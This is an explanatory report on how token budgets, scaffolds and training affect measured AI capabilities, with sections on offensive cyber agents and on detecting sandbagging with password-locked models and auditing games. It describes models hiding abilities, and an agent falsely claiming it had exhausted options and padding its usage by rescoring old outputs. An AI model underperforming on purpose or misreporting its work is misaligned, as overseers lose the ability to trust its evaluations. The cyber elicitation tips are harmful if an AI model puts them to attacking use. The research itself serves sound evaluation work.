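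The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens and ends at 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% from 1 to 10 million tokens. So a software evaluation capped at 1 million tokens could still understate a model's capability by a lot. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 did not state a token limit.

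On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. This is weak evidence by itself, given the low threshold, but *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, had reported other evidence. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate also grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely.

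On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still making progress near the cap. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, after completing most of the 32 steps. Results at the high-budget end of such curves can come from very few runs. AISI's April 2026 chart of the same test included 15 runs of Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only five continued to 100 million.

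Extra computation helps with some security tasks more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of offensive capture-the-flag tasks, with a benchmark of defensive investigations. Success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, but more money and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive tasks. An evaluator who tested only defensive tasks to see whether a budget was large enough could wrongly conclude that it was also large enough for offensive ones.

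### Why newer models can lose more from a fixed budget

Longer tasks take more tokens, and newer models can do longer tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve the task. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and the trend implied billions for a week of work, though individual tasks varied widely around it. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which understates the ability of any model that could have completed them with more tokens.

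Older models also made poorer use of a large token budget. According to AISI, many of them lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. That began to change in November 2025. In the capture-the-flag results of McFadyen and colleagues, release date and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. Newer models solved more tasks and solved them more consistently, and both improvements were largest on the harder tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, however, newer models gained about as much from each tenfold increase as older ones did.

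On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The larger budget also made the trend among leading models of the previous year about 60% steeper, so the smaller budget had understated both the level of the capability and how fast it was growing.

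The 14-hour figure is rough. Two months earlier, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its longest task was 12 hours and that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, its newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate exceeds the length of any task it tested. Lyptus Research found a similar effect with a smaller budget increase. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 to 10 million tokens. That horizon uses a 50% success rate, so it is not comparable with AISI's.

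Newer models can also need fewer tokens for tasks that older models could already do. McFadyen and colleagues found this on four of the six benchmarks they checked, with the largest reductions on the capture-the-flag tasks. A token cap that was too tight for last year's model may therefore be more than enough for this year's model on the same tasks, but too tight again once the evaluator adds harder tasks.

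The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both newer OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Budgets will matter for those challenges in the same way they did for The Last Ones.

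### What a flat curve shows

On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points, but this is weak evidence that the model had reached its limit, because the runs hardly used that budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a separate language model judged that the last three or more answers were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench run, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, about a third, used up their tokens.

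The flat part of the HealthBench curve therefore reflects models that had stopped producing new answers, so it doesn't show how they would perform with 10 million tokens of work. They may have had nothing left to try, since the scaffold had repeatedly prompted them to take a different approach, or a different prompt or a stopping rule that waited longer might have kept them working. An evaluator could find out by letting a sample of the stopped runs continue.

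Scaffolds can also limit how much an agent gains from a larger budget. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an agent's step limit from 10 to 30 and found that the gains shrank as the limit rose. The agent often repeated the same command without making progress. Long runs could also fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), especially if the scaffold never trimmed the record of the run.

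In *AgentXploit* (2026), the success rate of OpenAI's coding agent Codex levelled off well below what was possible as its token cap rose. Codex exploited 38.4% of a set of security flaws at the first attempt with its default cap, 45.8% with four times as many tokens, and 46.3% with a cap matching that of AgentXploit, a system built for finding and exploiting such flaws. AgentXploit itself reached 59.3%, so the Codex results alone could have led an evaluator to put the limit too low, near 46%.

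A plateau is still useful evidence because, if the runs used their allotted tokens, the evaluator can stop attributing failures to the budget and examine her other assumptions. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publish evidence of the plateau.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens to spend can give them all to one run or divide them among ten. Let p(b) be the chance that a run with a budget of *b* tokens succeeds. One run with the whole budget *B* succeeds with probability p(B). If she splits the budget among *k* independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

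1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

Suppose a single run with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. If a run with 5 million tokens succeeds 5% of the time, ten of them have a 40% chance of at least one success, so splitting the budget is better. If the shorter run succeeds only 2% of the time, the chance is 18% and splitting is worse. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so splitting 50 million among ten runs would probably have failed.

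McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short runs with one long run at each benchmark's cap. Ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains were only 3 to 6 percentage points on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, where a model has to build up its work over many steps. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

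The HealthBench figure is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and in a check against stronger graders, about 17% of its scores were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. About as many were too low by that much, so McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out. That would be true of an average score, but this comparison counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs passes, so one score that is too high can be enough to count a failed task as solved. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid the problem because a program compares the submitted flag with the correct one.

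HealthBench shows that even when longer runs don't improve performance, using the same tokens differently still might. To rule out the budget as the cause of a failure, an evaluator has to try both longer runs and more runs.

### Whether repeated answers and feedback give too much credit

The methods in these experiments could overstate what a model can do, whereas the concern so far has been that tests understate it. The cumulative success curve can't fall, because a run keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. But a person using the model would have to decide which answer to trust.

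Success rates rose between the first submission and the best one by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 9 points without feedback and 25 with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 13 points without feedback and 16 with it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

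McFadyen and colleagues tested how much their scoring rule mattered by rescoring the no-feedback runs, counting only the first or only the last submission instead of the best. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, but this can be true only of the last submission, because the first scored 13 points below the best. Models that found a correct solution on that benchmark therefore kept it. The findings about larger budgets and split budgets held under all three rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

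Longer runs can lower scores when only the final result counts. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate the redshift of astronomical objects (how far their light has shifted towards longer wavelengths). The score was R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Agents with no extra information scored −0.43 on a short budget and −0.71 on a long one, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. Agents that knew what the solution's interface should look like improved with more time, from −0.61 to −0.38. Agents that had the full procedure matched the reference score on every budget.

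Whether the generous rules are fair for a dangerous capability depends on what an attacker can check. Someone who asks a difficult question from Humanity's Last Exam has no answer key, so they could not expect the 15-point gain from a larger budget with feedback. The 8-point gain without feedback is more realistic, but it still counts any correct answer the model gave along the way. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where something outside the model can verify the result, such as whether code runs.

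Cyberattacks often meet this condition. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker usually knows at once whether a stolen password works or a hidden file has opened. Telling the model whether a submitted flag is correct adds little to this, except that the model learns not to stop at a wrong one. A real attacker might get no such warning about a decoy database full of invented records.

Attackers also need to be able to try again. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those whose responses depend on earlier attempts. An attacker can reset a program on their own computer after each attempt, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a network may block the attacker's address. The chance of at least one success in many attempts is the right measure for targets that can be reset or copied. Wei and colleagues use the success rate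 of a single attempt for the others.

"Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents" tested how far an attacker could improve an agent with 8 hours on one graphics processor, for less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model, and solved 58% of 36 tasks from a competition for high school students in a single attempt. When the target could be reset after each failure, the best method was to have the model read the record of the failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions for the next one. This raised the success rate to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, and worked better than repeating the same prompt. The model is now old and the tasks are easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems. However, the method requires only a signal that the attempt failed and a fresh copy of the target.

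Our evaluator gives the model five attempts, each on a fresh server, which assumes an attacker who can copy the target. If the real server would raise an alarm after one failed attempt, she should also report the single-attempt success rate, and let the model practise on other servers first, as a careful attacker would. For a harmful task that takes weeks to verify, such as a laboratory procedure, it is unrealistic to give the model instant feedback or credit for the best of many answers, so she should score the answer it finally chooses.

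## Experiments that vary scaffolds, tools and post-training

A model that fails a task even with plenty of tokens may have had a poor scaffold or too little training in using one. Researchers test for this by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the scaffold, the tools or the model's training. Their results range from no detectable difference to a doubling of the score.

### METR's 2024 experiment

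Developers train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use tools. In March 2024 METR estimated how much post-training and scaffolding each add to a model's capabilities. Its example evaluation protocol included a safety margin for later improvements of this kind, and the experiment gave a rough idea of their size.

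METR used 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, cloning a simple online game and answering hard science questions with a browser. It did not design them to test dangerous capabilities. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by that point.

With the simplest scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python, the GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 on 30%. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In its most advanced scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This raised the score to 38%.

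The last 8 points were not statistically significant. Each of the two scores had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if we treat them as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR's improvements may therefore have had no effect, or they may have raised GPT-4's success rate by half.

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. Making a model less capable was easier, since two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

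METR gave reasons its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and had kept some groups of tasks only if a related model solved at least one task in the group. Selecting tasks this way tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap between 5% and 30%.

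Other reasons suggested that larger improvements were possible. METR could train the model only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. Dangerous tasks may also be less like those OpenAI trained its model for, which would leave more room for easy improvements.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

Software engineers mostly use current models through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies have tuned for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested whether models perform much better in these products than in its general-purpose scaffolds, which would mean that its published time horizons are too low.

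METR mostly uses two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

It used bootstrap samples to judge the differences. A bootstrap sample is a new set of tasks drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Recalculating the result on many such samples shows how much it depends on which tasks were in the test. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in about 85%, but a standard significance test would require about 97.5%.

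These percentages show how sure METR can be about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is. A figure near 50% can mean that two scaffolds are almost equally good, or that the test is too noisy to show which is better.

METR checked whether its token limits had put the commercial products at a disadvantage. The limits were 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 was still improving in Claude Code near the end of its limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

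METR also read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored those runs. Because METR checked only tasks on which the commercial products had done badly, the corrections could raise the products' scores but not lower them. METR's conclusion that its own scaffolds are good enough is more credible because the corrections worked against it.

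The choice of ReAct for one model and Triframe for the other also matters. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so running both in the same scaffold would put one at a disadvantage, even though the conditions would look equal.

One possible reason the commercial products had no clear advantage is that people normally use them interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway.

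METR thought small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, might improve the products moderately. It also thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better there, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. A gain somewhat smaller than a doubling would still matter for a model close to a level of concern.

METR had seen no major improvement in earlier tests either, including one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, but a reply to the post pointed out that it had.

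### Larger differences on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of the questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second alternated between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

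On the harder questions, the models answered the following percentages correctly:

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The study's headline result, the 28-point difference for Opus 4.7, depends on which attempts are counted. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models ended many attempts in the two planning scaffolds, and the table excludes those attempts. If they count as failures, the difference shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them could also inflate the planning scaffolds' scores if the fault occurred mostly on hard questions.

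The other weakness is that ReAct had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and had no text editor. Opus 4.7's scores on the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, differed by only about 1 point. Most of its 28-point difference could therefore have come from the tools.

Other models differed in which of the two planning scaffolds worked better, as in METR's preliminary measurements. Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points higher with a rater, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher without one. Both differences were statistically significant, and tools can't explain them.

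Starace measured sensitivity to scaffolds as the best score minus the worst. This can never be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would show some difference by chance. The 6-point difference for GPT-5.5 may be due entirely to chance, because none of its pairwise comparisons was significant.

Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Anthropic's models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the differences fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. They did not fit it on the harder questions, where the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points. All models ran with extended reasoning turned off, and a model that reasons at length before acting might gain less from a separate planning step.

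### A scaffold that hid the answer options

A scaffold can also change the question a model receives. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These benchmarks measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, but the study is unusually large, with 60,112 scored answers, and it traced one effect to a specific cause.

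The models answered either directly or in one of three scaffolds. Two of these, ReAct and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticised the answer, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the copies working on the parts almost never saw the answer options.

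Gringras then gave those copies the options again. Out of 200 questions, Opus 4.6 answered 189 safely when asked directly, 157 in map-reduce, and 186 in map-reduce with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. A fault in the scaffold therefore caused much of the apparent loss of safety, but restoring the options also changed the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the two effects exactly.

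The averages hid large differences between models. In map-reduce, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy benchmark, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher on the same questions.

### Agents that stop too early

In June 2026, other researchers found that simple changes roughly doubled an agent's score on optimisation tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would lead a second model to produce poems a judge liked. It did not know the judge's preferences, but it could have a limited number of poems scored. The researchers noticed that the larger this allowance, the smaller the share the agent used before submitting its answer.

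With GPT-5.5 as the agent, telling it that near-perfect scores were possible was enough on its own to raise the result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale. The agent learned more from each scored poem rather than having more poems scored.

Getting the agent to continue was harder. When the scaffold replied to each submission with an instruction to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had exhausted its options, although on average more than half of its allowance was left. When the scaffold required it to use 95% of the allowance, the agent used up the rest by having poems from old prompts rescored. Replacing the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that received a summary and all the files worked better. Combined with the better prompt, this roughly doubled the score at every allowance tested.

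Writing poetry is very different from carrying out a cyberattack, and the researchers knew that a high score was achievable, while an attacker might not know that success is possible. But an attacker can still tell the model that it is. The improvement appeared with all five judges, so it did not depend on one unusual task. Our evaluator could check her five failed runs for the same problem. If the model gave up with most of its two million tokens unused, a fresh copy might get further.

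### Whether large gains remain untapped

METR's results suggest that a competent scaffold is enough to elicit most of a model's capabilities, while the optimisation experiment suggests that agents perform well below their capabilities by default. People who work on AI safety disagree about which result is more typical.

Those who expect large untapped gains cite GPT-3. When it came out, nobody knew most of the uses people later found for it. Companies now put more effort into building the next model than into exploring the current one, so they may leave much undiscovered. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so an evaluator's methods would also have to match those that engineers invent over the following years. On this view, critics' inability to name a specific hidden capability today proves little, because no one could have named the later ones when GPT-3 came out.

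Sceptics argue that developers now do most of the elicitation themselves. During post-training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and they spend far more on it than any outside evaluator could. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's training improved performance about three times as much as METR's own work did. Sceptics also note that models often fail because they misunderstand unfamiliar code, which better software around the model can't fix. And if a prompt works only because an expert wrote detailed instructions for one task, some of the model's success is due to the expert.

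Sceptics accept that models may underperform on messy tasks that are hard to score and therefore hard to train on. They propose a conservative upper limit, which assumes that with better elicitation the model could do as well on messy tasks as on those its developer trained it for. This helps when the two kinds of task are comparable, but the limit is less clear for a skill such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, which has no close equivalent in software.

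One way to test the two views is to ask whether an older model in a better scaffold can match a newer one. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 66.4% in OpenHands, a more elaborate one. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 64.9% in the minimal scaffold, so the better scaffold improved the score about as much as one model release did. Several releases improved it more, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the minimal scaffold, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

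These scores support a position between the two. Scaffolds can make a model look a generation stronger, which is enough to invalidate a negative result near a threshold, but the scores show no larger effect. They come from a public leaderboard for a kind of task that developers have trained heavily for, so they are weaker evidence about other tasks.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, predicted that by the end of the year models would succeed half the time on fairly difficult, easy-to-check software tasks that take a person years or even decades. It describes the author's own scaffold as mostly dividing a task into parts. If scaffolds this simple work so well on such tasks, time horizons measured on other tasks are weak evidence of how well models do on these.

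### Why the experiments disagree

Task type explains some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full coding product, using ten Chinese models. On SWE-Bench Pro, where most repairs affect a few files, OpenCode's advantage for the Qwen models was about 6 points for the weakest and 2.7 for the strongest. On ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding an entire program, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode, and the strongest Qwen model gained 8.8 points. The more complex scaffold helped weaker models most on familiar tasks, but only strong models could make use of it on long, open-ended ones.

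Starace found the same split between easy and hard GAIA questions for Anthropic's models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that her scaffold matters less because the new model is stronger, particularly if she has made the tasks harder to match.

The same technique can help on one task and hurt on another. Shortening the agent's record of its earlier work improved its results in the optimisation experiment, but Hu and colleagues found that it lowered ProgramBench scores by about 4 to 5 points because the model lost requirements it needed later. Giving the model proper tools for reading and editing files raised ProgramBench scores by about the same amount.

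Gains also depend on how good the first scaffold was. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds that it had refined through years of use, so there was little room for improvement, whereas Starace's baseline was an unmodified default. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when it switched from a public scaffold, or harness, to its developer's own. The teams behind such scaffolds had very different budgets, so the size of a gain partly reflects how much work went into each scaffold.

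*From Question Answering to Task Completion* concluded that scaffold complexity does not predict success and that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can nearly match a full one. An evaluator who sees no gain from a more elaborate scaffold may therefore be wrong to conclude that elicitation is exhausted, since other changes, such as better tools, might still help.

### What a null result can rule out

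When a change of scaffold makes no significant difference, the confidence interval shows how large a difference the test could have missed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences were not significant. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 2 points lower in the Goose scaffold than in OpenCode, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 points lower to 8 points higher. That interval excludes a 20-point advantage for either scaffold but not a 7-point advantage.

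Gringras's study supports a stronger conclusion, that ReAct made little difference on average. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided that a difference of less than 2 points would be too small to matter. The interval for ReAct ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a loss of 0.3, entirely within that margin. Getting an interval this narrow took thousands of short questions. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, Vats and Golev would have needed about 1,250 tasks to get within 2 points, which is impractical for cyberattacks that take hours to run.

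OpenCode and Goose would probably not have had equal pass rates under a tight token budget. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task, although part of that difference may reflect how the two programs count tokens. Only six of the 50 tasks involved security, so the overall result provides very little evidence about hacking.

Even a precise null result covers only the scaffolds in the comparison. On GAIA, Haiku 4.5 scored 31% in ReAct, 25% in the scaffold that plans first, and 51% in the third scaffold. Someone who had tried only the first two might have concluded that the model could not do much better than 31%. Our evaluator can learn more from a model's failure in several scaffolds if they differ in the features most likely to have caused the failure, such as how they summarise the record, and if one of them is already known to work well for that family of models.

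## Experiments in which the hidden capability is known

A model that fails in several scaffolds may still have an ability that none of them elicited. The evaluator can't rule this out by studying that model alone, because she doesn't know what it can do. But she can test her methods on another model whose ability she knows. If they don't elicit the ability there, their failure to elicit one in other models is only weak evidence that it is absent.

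Such a check is called a positive control. Biologists who run a Western blot include a sample known to contain the protein. If that sample shows nothing, the blot has failed, and a blank result for the other samples doesn't show that they lack the protein. In a capability evaluation, the control tests the assumption that the elicitation would have found the capability if the model had it. The evaluator must establish this to meet Mayo's severity requirement.

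### Models with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built positive controls for language models. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the skill. For example, it can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French dictionary.

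A password-locked model shows a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it performs like a much weaker model. The researchers know the password, so they can measure the hidden capability, then try to recover it by other means and compare the two scores.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked small models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, on tasks that included writing code, solving maths problems and answering multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on correct demonstrations. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

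When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models stayed below their true ability no matter how many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on maths, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

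### The Elicitation Game

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation methods on standard password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which they designed to be harder to unlock. A circuit-broken model also has different internal representations when the password is absent.

The methods change different parts of the system. Prompting changes only the text, for example by adding solved examples or by writing the first few words of the model's answer (a prefill). Activation steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

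On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability to write code. An evaluator whose positive control used multiple-choice questions could therefore have confirmed that her prompts worked and still missed a hidden ability to write code. The control has to resemble the real test in both task type and method. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible and suggest that combining methods helps.

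### Intervening on attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of suppressed ability in models' attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. They recorded the heads' outputs while a model answered 400 questions, first under instructions to answer correctly and then under instructions and incentives to answer wrongly. They linked heads whose outputs varied together, kept the strongest quarter of the links, and sorted the heads into groups.

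In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming groups, heads had fewer links within their own groups when the model was underperforming. Rewording the honest instruction had a smaller effect. Silencing the heads that had lost the most links raised an underperforming Mistral model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 24% to 53%, whereas silencing random heads left it at about 22%. Across all 16 combinations, silencing the selected heads lowered the score under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points.

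In the final version of the method, the researchers trained a few parameters for each selected head on correct demonstrations. They compared it with prefill, five solved examples, and random noise added to the weights, which may disrupt the suppression before it damages the skill. They also compared it with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a cheaper form that trains a small number of added parameters. These are the percentages of MMLU questions that models answered correctly despite the instruction to underperform, with four demonstrations for the methods that needed them:

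| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No elicitation | 24 | 27 | 47 | 17 |
| Prefill | 31 | 68 | 42 | 28 |
| Five solved examples | 16 | 73 | 51 | 20 |
| Noise | 33 | 56 | 46 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 65 | 57 | 60 | 74 |
| Fine-tuning (full) | 68 | 64 | 62 | – |
| Trained attention heads | 71 | 70 | 64 | 77 |

The new method did better than the other training methods on all four models. Putting five solved examples in the prompt did even better on Qwen, but it made Mistral worse. Combining methods didn't always help. Silencing heads alone brought Mistral to 53%, compared with 37% when combined with a prefill and 19% when combined with solved examples.

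Fine-tuning on four demonstrations was also unreliable. Full fine-tuning of Qwen had a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs, so an evaluator who trained the model once could have mistaken an unlucky run for a lack of ability. With sixteen demonstrations, the standard deviation fell to 2 points. The average rose to 74%, slightly above the new method's 71% with the same number of demonstrations.

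Niyigaba and colleagues also tested Mistral models of the two kinds from *The Elicitation Game*, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
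| Fine-tuning (full) | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Trained attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than prompting on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict Hofstätter and colleagues' advice. Too few demonstrations may explain the result. If the researchers again used only four, they used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores with the password, so it shows which methods did better but not what share of the hidden ability they recovered.

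No method was best on every model, so an evaluator who relied on only one could underestimate a model's capability. On the circuit-broken base model, solved examples alone got 27%, while a prefill got 61%.

The attention-head method also requires comparing two conditions, one in which the model tries and one in which it doesn't. For the locked models, the researchers used a prefill in place of the honest condition, which worked because a prefill already recovered part of the ability. An evaluator with no prompt that raises the score could not make this comparison.

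### Whether the model is trying

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could identify them. One team at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team had to identify those two.

The second team first read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The team classified only one of the five models correctly and suspected all three honest ones. One of these was a small Llama model that the first team had padded to look larger. The second team expected better performance from a model of that apparent size, so it found the model's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

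In a second round the team could also train the models, and it got two of the five right. Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the performance of both models that were hiding an ability, but the team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

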